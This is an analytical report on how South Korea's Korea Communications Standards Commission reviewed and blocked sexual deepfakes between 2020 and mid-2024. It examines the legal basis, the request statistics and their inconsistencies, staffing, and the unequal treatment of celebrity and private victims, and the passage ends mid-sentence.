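# How South Korea's Communications Standards Commission Handled Sexual Deepfakes, 2020 to mid-2024

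## What was a correction request, and how did sexual deepfakes come under it?

The Korea Communications Standards Commission (KCSC) reviewed broadcast programmes and online content in South Korea from 2008 until 2025, when it was reorganised and renamed. Its main tool against online content was the correction request, a formal request that a website or platform delete an item or that internet providers block access to it in Korea. Since June 2020, the KCSC's published counts have listed sexual deepfakes separately. These are sexual images or videos made by inserting a real person's face, body or voice without consent. The Korean legal term is "false video", which covers composites made by hand as well as those made with AI.

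### The KCSC and the KCC

The KCSC had nine commissioners. Article 18 of its founding statute, published in English as the Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Act on the Establishment and Operation of Korea Communications Commission* (2008), set out who could serve and how they were chosen. The President appointed all nine for three-year terms but could freely choose only three. The Speaker of the National Assembly recommended three after consulting the parties' floor leaders, and the relevant Assembly committee recommended another three. Most serving public officials could not be commissioners, nor could anyone who had worked in the broadcasting or telecommunications business in the previous three years. On paper the commissioners were independent, and Article 20 forbade outside interference in their work.

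The same statute governed the Korea Communications Commission (KCC), a separate body with a similar name. The KCC was a five-member central government agency under the President that regulated broadcasters and telecommunications companies. The KCSC could review content and ask for its removal, but if a company refused, the KCSC had to turn to the KCC, which could issue orders. According to Yoon (2023) in *A Study of Internet Content Regulation in South Korea*, legislators divided the roles this way out of concern for free expression, because they wanted civilians outside the government to judge content and a regulator to compel compliance. Yoon doubts that the arrangement still makes sense, since it slows enforcement and makes it unclear who is responsible.

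That doubt arises partly because Korean courts have not treated the KCSC as a private body or its requests as mere advice. As Yoon recounts, judges have held that a correction request is an exercise of public power. The recipient has a legal duty to report what it did, and refusal can lead to an order. The Seoul High Court added in 2012 that a request can lead to a post being removed without its author's agreement, and can even extend to closing the author's account. As a result, ordinary users as well as platforms can sue to have a request annulled.

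### Deletion, blocking and informal requests

Under Article 8 of the statute's enforcement decree, the KCSC could request measures including deletion or access blocking, suspension or termination of a user's account, and warning labels for material harmful to minors. This describes the text in force from May 2018 (법제처 [Ministry of Government Legislation], *방송통신위원회의 설치 및 운영에 관한 법률 시행령*, 2018).

The decree lists both deletion and access blocking. Deletion removes the file from its server, so someone who controls that server has to act. Access blocking leaves the file in place, but Korean internet providers stop their customers from reaching the address. Everyone else can still open it. The KCSC relied on blocking for material on foreign sites.

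The KCSC could also make a self-regulation request, an informal request that a platform remove something under the platform's own rules, which needed no formal decision by commissioners. Cha, in *Amid Flood of Digital Sex Crimes... Broadcasting Review Committee 5th Term Delayed*, reported that such requests continued in early 2021, when the KCSC had no sitting commissioners and formal reviews were piling up. A KCSC official had told The Korea Times (2020) that Google and Facebook had started to accept the commission's deletion requests.

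In the opening months of 2020, blocks and self-regulation requests to overseas companies far outnumbered deletions. Koo's *Over 10,000 Cases of 'n번방' Similar Digital Sex Crimes This Year Alone* lists 5,224 blocked items of digital sex crime material, 7,310 self-regulation requests and 2 deletions.

### One case, from report to request

A woman who found a sexual composite of herself on a pornography site hosted abroad could report it to the KCSC directly, or go to the police or a victim support agency, which would pass the request on. *Analysis of Changes in Digital Sex Crimes and Evaluation of Policy Implementation* (Kim, Kim and Hong, 2024) charts these routes and shows hotlines connecting the agencies. KCSC staff also searched for such material themselves, so she might never have to report it.

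The KCSC then needed evidence and a legal ground. Article 25 of the founding statute allowed its chairperson to ask service providers for relevant data. The ground could come from Article 44-7 of the Network Act, the main Korean law on online services. That article bans the circulation of several kinds of illegal information. In the December 2021 text, 법제처's *정보통신망 이용촉진 및 정보보호 등에 관한 법률* (2021), the list begins with obscene material and ends with a catch-all for information that aims at, incites or assists a crime. The KCSC's own review rules also required commissioners to consider how much of the material was unlawful, its purpose and its context.

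In principle, the person who posted the image had a right to be heard first. Article 25 let the KCSC skip the hearing if the matter was urgent for public safety or welfare, or if a hearing was clearly impracticable or unnecessary and nobody knew how to contact the poster. One of these exceptions would presumably apply to nearly every anonymous upload to a foreign pornography site.

Commissioners decided whether to request correction. The decree provided for only two regular meetings of the full commission a month, which is too slow for an image that people are copying by the hour. But the statute also allowed subcommittees of up to five commissioners, and the KCSC used its Digital Sex Crime Review Subcommittee for this work. When new commissioners took office in August 2021, this subcommittee was the first part of the KCSC to start work. On 10 August it decided to request correction of 52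 items filmed and distributed without the victims' consent, according to Kim, in *KCSC's First Task After Official Launch*. By the end of that month the subcommittee had met 17 times and was reviewing about 500 cases a day, according to Cha, in *'Late Start' 5th Broadcasting Communications Deliberation Committee Resolves Backlog*. Under electronic review, commissioners could also decide cases online without meeting, so requests could go out within about a day.

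It is unclear how carefully anyone could examine 500 cases a day. Yoon reports that over 93% of all the online cases the KCSC reviewed in 2020 and 2021 ended in a correction request, and cites earlier critics who called the process mechanical. That percentage covers all types of content, including gambling and drugs. Careful reviewers would also be expected to issue correction requests in most cases where people complained about sexual images of themselves, so a high rate is weak evidence that the reviews were mechanical.

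Once the subcommittee had decided, the request went to whoever could carry it out, which for our imaginary victim meant Korean internet providers. The recipient had to report the result without delay. Either the recipient or the affected user could object within 15 days, and the KCSC then had 15 days to rule. They could not object a second time, but they could still go to court.

According to Yoon, a Seoul court held in 2017 that the KCSC could block an entire website only in exceptional cases, where blocking was unavoidable and the site as a whole counted as unlawful. The court found that the KCSC had acted illegally in that case because it had not looked into whether it could block the unlawful items individually.

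### If the recipient refused

Asia Economy reported in October 2021 that the KCSC either made a voluntary request or reviewed the material and issued a correction request. The KCC could order deletion only if the recipient did not comply. The article also reported a committee's complaint that victims' videos remained exposed to further distribution during this process.

Whether the KCC had to order a provider to stop handling material depended on the material's legal category. If it was obscene, the KCSC could ask for an order, and the KCC could decide whether to issue one. If it fell under the catch-all category for crime, Article 44-7 of the Network Act required the KCC to issue the order, but only after the head of a central government agency had asked for action, the KCSC had reviewed the material within seven days and made a correction request, and the provider had failed to comply.

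For illegally filmed real footage, the head of an investigating agency could also make that initial request, which could lead to a compulsory order. The 2021 text does not give investigators this route for deepfakes, because it refers to filmed material under Article 14 of the Sexual Crimes Punishment Act but not to the composites in Article 14-2. This may have been an oversight, since Article 44-9 of the same Network Act names both.

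### How deepfakes entered a system built for hidden cameras

The KCSC used the term "digital sex crime information" for four kinds of material: illegal filming, sexual deepfakes, disclosures of a victim's identity, and the sexual misuse of a person's likeness. Illegal filming, meaning real sexual footage recorded or shared without the subject's consent, was by far the largest.

Illegal filming was also the problem the system was meant to address. Prosecutions for it rose from 585 in 2008 to 6,615 in 2017, and in 2018 there were mass protests against government inaction. Human Rights Watch (2021) describes the protests, and the prosecution figures come from a separate Human Rights Watch publication of the same year. The KCSC's caseload was also growing quickly. In autumn 2019 the commission set up a 16-member digital sex crime monitoring unit, which was working round the clock from October.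 The Malay Mail (2019) account is about hidden cameras and "revenge porn", private sex videos that former partners and others share without permission.

The KCSC was already handling sexual composites by March 2020. Koo, writing that month, lists among its digital sex crime cases images that combined minors' faces with pornography, and *jiin neungyok* ("insulting an acquaintance"), in which people made sexual composites of someone they knew. There was no specific offence at the time, and Cho and Song explain in *'Deepfake and Realdoll'... Double Standards Amid Similar Concerns* that prosecutors could charge only defamation or the distribution of obscene material, both of which were hard to prove.

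The KCSC did not need a criminal conviction to act, and two of its own review rules fit sexual deepfakes fairly well. One covered obscenity, and the other covered posting someone's photograph or video without authority in a way that seriously violated their personal rights. A deepfake was probably much more likely to lead to a correction request if reviewers treated it as a sex crime than if they treated it as a violation of personal rights. Yoon finds that only 19.8% of personal rights cases, which include privacy, defamation and misuse of a person's image, ended in a correction request in 2020, and 15.1% in 2021.

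### The Nth Room case and Article 14-2

The law changed because of the Nth Room case, in which perpetrators coerced many women, including minors, into making sexually exploitative videos through the messaging app Telegram. The public learned its scale in early 2020, and within months the government and the National Assembly responded with heavier penalties and new duties for internet companies. The response also included the new deepfake offence, although deepfakes were not central to the case.

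The Assembly passed an amendment to the Network Act on 20 May 2020, and Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted amendment to Network Act including content moderation requirements* dates its later steps to December 2020 and January 2021. Article 44-9 now required larger providers to appoint someone responsible for stopping the circulation of illegally filmed material "and the like", a phrase that expressly included deepfakes. A parallel change to the Telecommunications Business Act introduced fines of up to 3% of sales for companies that deliberately failed to delete or block such material. Asia Economy's *'Nth Room Prevention Act' Fully Enforced... 3% Penalty on Sales Imposed* reported that companies unsure about an item could ask the KCSC to review it. File-hosting services and sites where users share public posts had separate technical duties. The draft rules in Asia Economy's *'Nth Room Prevention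 Act' Applied to Internet Businesses* set the threshold for those sites at annual sales above 1 billion won or more than 100,000 daily users, and also covered companies with earlier corrective orders over illegal filming.

The new offence was Article 14-2 of the Sexual Crimes Punishment Act, in force from 25 June 2020. Its elements appear in the Supreme Court of Korea's *디지털 성범죄 양형기준* (2020), the sentencing guidelines for digital sex crimes. The article covered two main acts:

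- **Making.** A person edits, combines or processes a photograph, video or recording of someone's face, body or voice, against that person's will, into a form that could arouse sexual desire or shame. The maker must intend to distribute, sell, rent out, provide or publicly show the result.
- **Distributing.** A person distributes, sells, rents out, provides or publicly shows such a composite or a copy of it. This applied even if the subject had agreed to the making, so long as the later distribution was against their will.

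According to Cho and Song, the maximum penalty was five years in prison or a fine of 50 million won, rising to seven years in prison for distributing the material online for profit. Habitual offenders faced heavier penalties.

The test was therefore whether an image was made or shared against a particular person's will, with making and sharing judged separately. A wholly invented face would depict no one whose will could be overridden. The test is also easier to apply to a victim's complaint than to an image found through monitoring. Someone who reports a composite of herself makes clear that she did not consent, whereas a KCSC employee who finds the same image has to infer whether she did.

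Until the 2024 amendments, it was not an offence under the article to make a sexual deepfake with no intention of showing it to anybody, or to buy, store or watch one. For real footage, the sentencing guidelines list possession, purchase, storage and viewing as crimes, with a usual range of six months to one year in prison, but they have no such entry for deepfakes. The usual range for distribution was also lower for deepfakes, at six to eighteen months, than for illegally filmed material, at one year to two and a half years.

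Article 14-2 made a sexual deepfake the product of a specific sex crime for the KCSC, which had previously treated it as obscene material or a misuse of someone's picture. The gaps in the article mattered less for removal than for punishment, because the KCSC dealt with content and did not need to find an offender. However, Article 21 of the KCSC's founding statute limited its power to information "disclosed to the public" and distributed over networks. On a plain reading, that excludes a deepfake kept on someone's phone, and probably one that a few people share in a closed chat room.

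## How many requests did the KCSC make, and what do the numbers measure?

The KCSC made 1,913 correction requests against sexual deepfakes in 2021, 3,574 in 2022 and 7,187 in 2023. The yearly figures below come from a February 2025 KCSC release, which Baek and Park (2025) reproduce in *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제*, a study of deepfake sex crime for Gyeonggi Province's women and family foundation. The figures for early 2024 come from The Asia Business Daily's *"Youth Also Victims"… Deepfake-Abused Fake Sexual Videos Surge 84%*. The growth rates, monthly averages and shares are calculated from those counts.

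| Period | Sexual deepfake requests | Change on previous year | Average per month | All digital sex crime requests | Deepfake share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 (deepfakes from late June) | 473 | – | about 76 | 35,550 (whole year) | not comparable |
| 2021 | 1,913 | not comparable | 159 | 25,879 | 7.4% |
| 2022 | 3,574 | +87% | 298 | 54,994 | 6.5% |
| 2023 | 7,187 | +101% | 599 | 66,929 | 10.7% |
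| January–June 2024 | 6,071 | disputed (see below) | 1,012 | 35,737 | 17.0% |

Even in the first half of 2024, illegal filming still made up more than four-fifths of the requests.

### What counted as one case

A "case" in these counts was probably one web address, because internet providers block addresses and blocking was nearly all the KCSC asked for. In November 2021, it requested blocks on 614 "cases of information" over deepfakes of K-pop singers, according to Cha, in *K-Pop Idol Deepfake Damage... Broadcasting Review Committee Urges Agencies to Actively Report*. Of the 184,722 digital sex crime items it reviewed from 2019 to August 2023, 183,489 ended in a block, as The Asia Business Daily's *Among 180,000 Digital Sex Crime Reviews, Only 509 Cases Resulted in 'Deletion'* (2023) reported.

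If each case was one web address, a video posted on ten sites made ten cases, while a page holding a whole gallery might have made only one. A single victim could account for hundreds of cases. The count could also rise without any new images, because a site that moved to a new address would need a new request. The 7,187 requests made in 2023 therefore cannot be read as a count of victims or videos.

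Press accounts also mix up the reports the KCSC received, the cases its commissioners reviewed, and the requests it then made. Gong (2024) wrote in *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes* that the KCSC had received nearly 6,500 requests to tackle deepfakes between January and July 2024. But according to KCSC data in The Asia Business Daily's *Digital Sex Crimes, Telegram Is Just the Tip of the Iceberg*, the KCSC itself made 6,542 correction requests in those seven months, so Gong almost certainly described requests it had made as requests it had received.

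A rough sum supports this. The KCSC made 1,519 requests in August 2024 and an average of 3,789 a month from September to December, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Comprehensive Measures Against Deepfake Sexual Crime Videos Lead to 2.5x Increase*. Adding these to the 6,542 gives 23,217, which is within 0.5% of the KCSC's own 2024 total of 23,107.

The commissioners reviewed 35,603 digital sex crime cases in 2020, 26,000 in 2021 and 55,287 in 2022. More than 99% of these reviews led to a request each year, so confusing reviews with requests makes little difference to the totals. None of these counts shows how many reports the KCSC received. KCSC staff prepared each case before it reached the commissioners, as Cha described in 2021, and weak or incomplete reports could have dropped out at that point. The 99% rate therefore doesn't show how many of the people who complained got a request.

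### Half a year without commissioners

The 2021 figure is a poor starting point for any trend because the KCSC could issue formal requests on only about 170 days of that year. The previous commissioners' term ended in late January. The opposition refused to recommend replacements until the presidential office disclosed its own candidates, a demand the ruling party called unprecedented. Kim reported that the new commissioners did not elect a chair until 9 August.

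Cha reported that about 90,000 cases of all kinds were pending by May. Meanwhile, staff resorted to self-regulation requests, which led platforms to delete or block 6,806 items between 30 January and 6 May, including 3,635 items of digital sex crime material. These removals did not count as correction requests, so they lowered the year's formal total. Some of the remaining material had probably also disappeared or moved before anyone could decide on it.

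The backlog had the opposite effect, because cases from the spring could still count toward 2021 if the commissioners reached them by December. Even so, requests against all digital sex crime fell by 27% in 2021 and then more than doubled in 2022.

Much of the first "doubling", in 2022, may therefore reflect the KCSC's return to a full year's work. Spread over only the days when the KCSC had commissioners, the 1,913 requests in 2021 come to roughly 340 a month, above the 2022 average of 298. That calculation overstates the 2021 rate, because the commissioners also worked through a backlog in those months. But requests against the rest of the digital sex crime category grew even faster in 2022 than requests against deepfakes, by 115% compared with 87%. Lawmakers and newspapers usually measure growth from 2021, which is an artificially low base.

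Cha's *1400 Cases of 'Fake Pornographic' Deepfakes... Kim Sang-hee Calls for Technology Regulation* gives different early figures. It reports 548 deepfakes "blocked and deleted" from 25 June to December 2020, compared with 473 in the formal series, and 1,408 from January to 24 September 2021. Adding the 614 K-pop requests from November 2021 to the 1,408 gives 2,022, more than the KCSC's formal total for the whole year. Cha's figures probably include informal removals, which would also explain how the count could keep growing while there were no commissioners.

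### Three incompatible figures for 2023

The total of 7,187 for 2023 is secure, but published accounts disagree about when in the year those requests came:

- The KCSC had made 3,046 requests "as of August", according to data it gave a lawmaker for The Asia Business Daily's *Creating and Selling Sexual Videos with Deepfake* (2023).
- It had made about 3,300 by the end of June, if the 6,071 requests in the first half of 2024 were an 84% increase on the same months of 2023, as The Asia Business Daily reported.
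- It had made only about 1,600 by the end of July, if the nearly 6,500 in the first seven months of 2024 were four times the earlier number, as Gong reported.

A running total cannot fall from 3,300 in June to 3,046 in August. The 84% increase is probably the mistake. The figure for the first half of 2024, 6,071, is 84% of the 2023 total of 7,187. The KCSC may well have announced that requests in six months had reached 84% of the previous year's total, and someone then misreported this as an 84% increase. This is a guess based on the arithmetic, but it removes the conflict, because the other two figures are consistent with each other.

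On these figures, the whole of the 2023 doubling happened after July. The KCSC made about 1,600 requests in the first seven months, or around 230 a month, which is below the 2022 average. The total reached 3,046 by the end of August, so it would have made some 1,400 in that month alone. It then made 4,141 in the last four months of the year, or just over 1,000 a month.

The deepfake share of the KCSC's work jumped at about the same time. Deepfakes were 7.4% of digital sex crime requests in 2021, 6.5% in 2022 and about 7% of the cases the KCSC handled in the first eight months of 2023. The share comes to roughly 16.5% for September to December 2023, and it was 17% in the first half of 2024.

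### Why the count rose

Faster review explains little of the rise in deepfake requests. Electronic review applied to all digital sex crime material, yet requests against illegal filming rose only 16%, from 51,202 in 2022 to 59,217 in 2023, and the 29,560 in the first half of 2024 were almost exactly half the 2023 total. Faster decisions also mostly change when a request goes out, and they add to a yearly count only when there is a backlog to clear, as there was in 2021.

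A change in monitoring fits the jump in the second half of 2023 much better. Because some cases came from the KCSC's own searches, the count depended partly on where staff looked and for how long. One campaign, the K-pop action of November 2021, produced 614 requests, about a third of that year's total. In 2024 the KCSC described its work on social media as "focused monitoring".

The monthly figures for 2024 also varied widely. Subtracting the half-year total from the seven-month total leaves 471 deepfake requests for July, less than half the average of the previous six months. There were 1,519 in August. After the KCSC announced special measures on 28 August, including more monitoring and a bigger effort to take victims' reports, the monthly average rose to 3,789. The amount of material online is unlikely to have halved in July and then grown eightfold by the autumn. However, the later rise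 can't be attributed to monitoring alone, because the public scandal that began in August would have brought in more reports anyway.

Independent evidence suggests that the amount of material was growing too. Baek and Park report that Security Hero, an American cybersecurity company, estimated that people made 21,019 pornographic deepfake videos worldwide in 2023, up from 3,725 in 2022. We can infer little about the exact rate in Korea from a company's worldwide estimate. If it is even roughly right, though, material grew faster than the KCSC's count, and that growth could explain a doubling of requests without any extra monitoring.

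The role of reports is the hardest to test without a count of them. The nearest substitute is the caseload of the government-funded centre that supports victims of digital sex crime and passes some of their requests to the KCSC. Baek and Park report that it handled 349 cases of sexual composites in 2020, 176 in 2021, 212 in 2022 and 423 in 2023. Demand for help therefore doubled in 2023, in line with the KCSC's requests. But the centre's 2023 figure was only about a fifth higher than its 2020 figure, and the KCSC's requests showed no similar drop in between.

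Most plausibly, the supply of deepfakes grew throughout, and how many the KCSC counted, and when, depended on its own searches. The rise from 1,913 to 7,187 is good evidence that the KCSC did more about deepfakes, but much weaker evidence that the number of deepfakes nearly quadrupled.

### Staff and daily caseload

The KCSC had few people for this work. According to Koo's *Blocking Domestic Access to Similar N-Banbang Sites Is Only a Temporary Measure*, 12 people received reports and supported reviews in 2020, working in four teams of three on two shifts a day. The Asia Business Daily's *Deepfake Sexual Crimes Up Twelvefold... Monitoring Staff Remain Stagnant* reports that eight staff were dedicated to reviewing digital sex crime material in 2021 and nine in 2025.

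The 12 staff counted in 2020 included people who took in reports, while the later figures seem to cover only reviewers, so the difference doesn't mean that the KCSC cut a third of its staff. The 16-member unit of 2019 isn't comparable either, because its job was monitoring. The later figures show that the KCSC added one reviewer in four years.

The Asia Business Daily also reported that the average number of cases reviewed each day rose from 136 in 2020 to 347 in 2024. These averages must cover all digital sex crime, although the article is about deepfakes. Dividing the KCSC's yearly totals for digital sex crime by these averages gives 261 days for 2020 and 271 for 2024, about the number of working days in a year. Deepfakes alone would come to about 85 cases a day in 2024.

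The same method gives around 250 cases a day for 2023, of which about 27 were deepfakes. With eight or nine reviewers, each would have handled about 30 cases a day, or one every 16 minutes over an eight-hour shift. That may be enough time for an obvious case, but it leaves little time to search for more material. None of the reviewers worked only on deepfakes.

With so few staff, more attention to one kind of material probably meant less for another. In July 2024, deepfake requests dropped to 471, while requests against other material in the category rose to about 6,200, from a monthly average of about 4,900 in the first half of the year. One month is not proof, but the change is consistent with the same people moving between tasks.

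### Why the police figures did not double

Police counted 156 reports of deepfake sex crime in 2021, 160 in 2022 and 180 in 2023, according to 김 (2024), in *Rising deepfake cases, stagnant police funding fuel public criticism over legal measures*. Reports rose 15% over those two years, while the KCSC's requests nearly quadrupled. The number of cases that police decided under Article 14-2, the deepfake offence, fell from 229 in 2021 to 160 and then 144, according to Minji Kim's *Shades of Deepfake, Digital Sex Crimes and Minor Protection*.

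The two police series do not match each other either, since police could hardly have decided 229 cases in 2021 from 156 reports. Some cases may have carried over from 2020. The definitions probably differ too. 김 describes the reports as crimes involving generative AI, whereas Article 14-2 also covers composites made by hand. Baek and Park found that the number of suspects rose from 78 in 2021 to 120 in 2023.

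Police figures can't be compared directly with the KCSC's, because a police case starts with an offence and may involve any number of images. The Asia Business Daily described a case in which police on Jeju Island arrested a suspect for making more than 3,000 fake videos of celebrities between August 2020 and October 2022. That is more than all the deepfake requests the KCSC made in 2020 and 2021 combined. Police also count victims separately from reports. In 2023 they counted 181 teenage victims of deepfake crime, but only 180 reports from people of all ages. The number of teenage victims had more than tripled from 53 in 2021.

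The KCSC could also act where police investigations stalled, because it did not need to find an offender. Police suspended 38.2% of their Article 14-2 cases in 2023, up from 28.8% in 2021, and nearly all of these were in a category used mainly when police cannot find the suspect. The 2023 suspension rate for all digital sex crime was 10.9%. The fall in police decisions is therefore weak evidence of a fall in crime.

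Many victims never went to the police. Baek and Park write that some gave up because they thought nobody would catch the offender. According to Minji Kim, police rules required officers to notify a minor's legal representative about the investigation, and some young victims dropped their complaints when they learned that their parents would find out.

Reports to police also rose, from 15 a month in 2023 to 42 a month between January and July 2024, when police received 297 in total. This increase came before the scandal of that August, so publicity from the scandal cannot account for it.

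The KCSC made about 23,100 deepfake requests in all of 2024. For 2025, The Asia Business Daily reports 15,808 requests to August, and The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026) reports the same number for the full year. The totals may match because the KCSC's digital sex crime subcommittee operated only until September 2025.

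## How were celebrities and private individuals treated?

The law on sexual deepfakes did not distinguish between celebrities and private individuals, but the KCSC found most of the material through its own searches, which were better suited to finding deepfakes of celebrities. Unless KCSC staff happened to find a deepfake of her, a private victim had to discover it herself or hear about it from someone else.

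### The K-pop action of November 2021

On 18 November 2021, the KCSC announced that it would request access blocking for 614 items, all using the likenesses of female K-pop singers. According to Cha, 418 of them (68.1%) were deepfake videos on illegal pornography sites and 196 (31.9%) were composite images on social media.

The KCSC cited Article 14-2, the deepfake offence, as its legal ground. It blamed "misguided fandom" for the material and said public regulation alone could not eradicate it. It urged entertainment agencies to take the lead in reporting deepfakes of their artists. Since the KCSC said its own monitoring had found the 614 items, agencies had probably been reporting very little.

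Fandom was at best a partial explanation. Two months earlier, Cha had reported the arrest of a man who took orders by messenger and sold composites of about 70 people, both celebrities and non-celebrities. His customers may have included fans, but he was selling the composites for profit.

### What the rules required

Neither Article 14-2 nor the KCSC's categories of digital sex crime information depended on whether the person was famous.

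The KCSC treated sexual and non-sexual fakes differently. In April 2024, scammers were using celebrities' faces without permission to lure people into investment schemes. According to The Asia Business Daily's *KCSC Takes Strong Action Against 'Celebrity Impersonation Scams', Urges Victims to Report*, the KCSC said that likeness rights were personal, so the person affected had to prove the harm before it could review the material. The KCSC therefore needed a complaint from a singer before it could review a fake advert that used her face, but it could act against fake pornography of her without one. Nothing in the rules stopped it from doing the same for a private individual.

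### Who was looking

Between 2021 and 2023, 10,693 of the KCSC's deepfake cases (84.3%) came from its own monitoring and 1,874 (14.7%) from complaints. The KCSC gave these figures to the lawmaker Go Min-jung, and The Asia Business Daily reported them in *Only 2% of illegal obscene materials deleted*.

Complaints cannot explain most of the growth in requests. Even if all three years' complaints had arrived in 2023, monitoring would still have produced about 5,200 of that year's 7,187 requests. Those 5,200 alone are nearly three times the total for 2021.

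Monitoring is more likely to catch deepfakes of celebrities, because an employee who sees a well-known singer in a pornographic video can be fairly sure that it is fake. A realistic deepfake of an unknown woman looks like any other pornography, unless the person who posted it names her or advertises it as a fake. A KCSC official told The Asia Business Daily that many victims did not know such videos of them existed.

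Where people shared the images also affected which ones the KCSC saw. Human Rights Now (2026), a Japanese organisation whose members visited the KCSC and Korean police in 2025, describes two common patterns. Some offenders made and swapped images of mutual acquaintances, while others made images of celebrities and shared them publicly. KCSC staff dealt only with public material, so they were much more likely to see the celebrity images.

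Associated Press' *In South Korea, deepfake porn wrecks women's lives and deepens gender conflict* describes a Seoul National University graduate who received fake nude images of herself on Telegram in 2021. The images were made from photos she had posted on the messaging app KakaoTalk, and one screenshot showed them in a chatroom with 42 people. KCSC staff searching public websites would have had almost no chance of finding the images in that chatroom, and she knew about them only because someone sent them to her.

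But two police cases cited during the 2023 parliamentary audit show that the division was not strict. The Asia Business Daily describes both:

- **Ordinary women.** Police in Namyangju, near Seoul, arrested a suspect who merged women's public profile photos with nude photos of other people. The suspect distributed the results on overseas websites from 5 to 16 August 2021.
- **Celebrities.** The Jeju suspect who made more than 3,000 fake videos used overseas subscription sites that charged $30 a month, and sold the videos through Telegram. Some of the celebrities were minors.

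Celebrities probably made up a large part of the 84.3% of cases that came from monitoring, but that figure does not measure how many cases involved celebrities. In the Namyangju case, fakes of private individuals reached websites that the KCSC could in principle search. In the Jeju case, some celebrity material was behind a paywall or in a messaging app, where monitoring was harder.

### What a private victim had to do

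Private victims had to find the material and then keep looking for new copies. Human Rights Watch's *My Life is Not Your Porn* (2021) found that survivors of digital sex crimes were expected to gather evidence and monitor the internet themselves, which forced them to keep looking at the abuse. The report drew on 38 interviews, 12 of them with survivors. In several cases involving faked or manipulated images, someone who knew the victim well had also impersonated her online, and she had to convince people that neither the images nor the account was hers.

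Baek and Park warn that repeated messages asking a victim whether she is the person in a video add to her distress. They suggest that someone who recognises an acquaintance in a video should seek expert advice or report it to the police or the KCSC as a third party.

The victim's complaint itself made clear that she had not consented, but she still had to identify the material and show that it depicted her. The Ministry of Education's guide for university students, *디지털 성폭력 SOS 가이드* (2025) ("Digital Sexual Violence SOS Guide"), advises a victim to confirm that she is the person shown, take screenshots, and record the exact web address. For a deepfake, it also advises her to provide the original photo or video that the offender used, presumably to help show what the offender changed. The guide postdates the 2024 crisis, but this evidence would have been just as useful before.

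She could then take one of three routes:

- **The KCSC.** She could report directly to the commission, which ran a telephone hotline for digital sex crime on the number 1377.
- **A victim support centre.** The main one was the Advocacy Center for Online Sexual Abuse Victims, run by a public institution. Women's Human Rights Institute of Korea's *Trends in image deletion support in South Korea* lists its services as counselling, deletion, monitoring for further copies, and referral to police, lawyers and doctors. According to the ministry's guide, the centre asks platforms to delete the material and turns to the KCSC if they refuse. To search for further copies it needs the image or video file, and a screenshot will not normally do.
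- **The platform.** 법제처's standard request form, introduced in December 2020, requires the applicant's name, phone number and email address, along with the location of the material and the reason for the request. Google accepts requests to remove fake sexual images from its search results from the person depicted or an authorised representative.

A victim who went to a platform on her own therefore had to give it her name. An organisation could apply in its own name instead, but this help depended on where she lived. In 2021, 14 institutions were authorised to request deletions for victims, and six cities and provinces had none, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Neglect Despite Requests to Delete Illegal Filming Materials... Operator's Arbitrary Judgment 'Problematic'*.

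A singer's agency could report deepfakes for her and ask her fans to search for them, while a private individual had no comparable group to help her. *HYBE intensifies efforts against AI deepfake exploitation with new reporting system* describes how HYBE, the company behind the group BTS, merged its artists' separate reporting channels into one portal. The new portal has a category for AI deepfakes.

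The KCSC made its reporting channel easier to find only after the 2024 crisis began. On 27 August, it put a banner for reporting deepfake sex crimes on its home page, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KCSC "Deepfake Sexual Crime Reports Accepted 24/7... In Consultation with Platforms"*.

### When the KCSC began to mention ordinary people

The November 2021 announcement was about singers, fans and agencies. On 18 July 2024, the KCSC said that sexual deepfakes targeted ordinary people as well as celebrities. It added that several recent incidents involving composites of teenagers had widened the harm, The Asia Business Daily reported.

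The KCSC had known for years that private individuals were among the victims. Its caseload in March 2020 already included composites of offenders' acquaintances, and police information that a lawmaker released in September 2021 described both celebrity and private victims. By February 2024 the press was warning that anyone could be a target. The Asia Business Daily's *Deepfake Blurring the Line Between Real and Fake* described an office worker in their twenties who received composites made from their own profile photos and revealing photos of a female idol. The sender threatened to send them to the victim's contacts unless paid $300. The July 2024 statement therefore reflected a change in the KCSC's emphasis more than new knowledge.

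Teenagers were already among the victims before the 2024 crisis. Between 1 January and 25 August 2024, 781 people asked the main support centre for help with deepfakes, and 288 of them (36.9%) were minors. Kim reports that the number of minors was 4.5 times the 2022 figure, which implies about 64 minors in 2022, or roughly 30% of the 212 sexual composite cases the centre handled that year. By 2024 their share had risen only moderately, while the number of people asking for help had more than tripled. The 2024 figures include the first days of the crisis, but most of the period came before it.

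The victims in police data were even younger. Teenagers made up 59.8% of the 527 victims recorded from 2021 to 2023, and people in their twenties another 32.1%, according to Yoon Seung-jin's *Koreans most targeted for deepfake pornography worldwide* (2024). Yoon calls the 527 "cases", but police received only 496 reports in those years, so the figure almost certainly counts victims. Police recorded 53 teenage victims in 2021 and 181 in 2023, which leaves about 81 for 2022. The number of teenage victims known to police therefore more than doubled in 2023, well before the KCSC's statement.

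The police and the support centre mainly dealt with people who came forward, whereas the KCSC mainly dealt with material its own staff found. Teenagers could therefore make up most of the victims known to police while singers appear in most of the material the KCSC blocked. The groups also overlap, since some of the celebrities in the Jeju case were minors.

### What is known about who was depicted

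No known KCSC count from before August 2024 separates celebrities from private individuals. The July 2024 figures divided requests by type of material, and the totals lawmakers published in 2021 and 2023 included no information about the victims.

The 614 items in the November 2021 action mean that celebrities accounted for at least 32% of that year's deepfake requests. There is no similar minimum for 2022 or 2023. The KCSC's counts do not show whether the doubling of requests in 2023 came from deepfakes of singers, students, or both. It is also impossible to determine whether the KCSC acted on private victims' complaints as quickly or as often as on agencies' reports.

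The most widely quoted figure on who appears in deepfakes comes from the cybersecurity company Security Hero, which reported in 2023 that Koreans accounted for 53% of the people or content it identified, followed by Americans at 20% and Japanese at 10%. Its sample came from ten pornography websites and from video platforms such as YouTube and Dailymotion.

People broadened the 53% figure as they repeated it. The Standard's *K pop agency vows strongest legal action against deepfake videos* says South Korean singers and actresses made up 53% of the individuals in the content the company reviewed. Yoon Seung-jin describes the figure as a share of celebrity deepfakes. But the chair of the National Assembly's science and technology committee said about 53% of deepfake pornography victims worldwide were Korean, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ruling and Opposition Parties Unite After a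 Long Time*.

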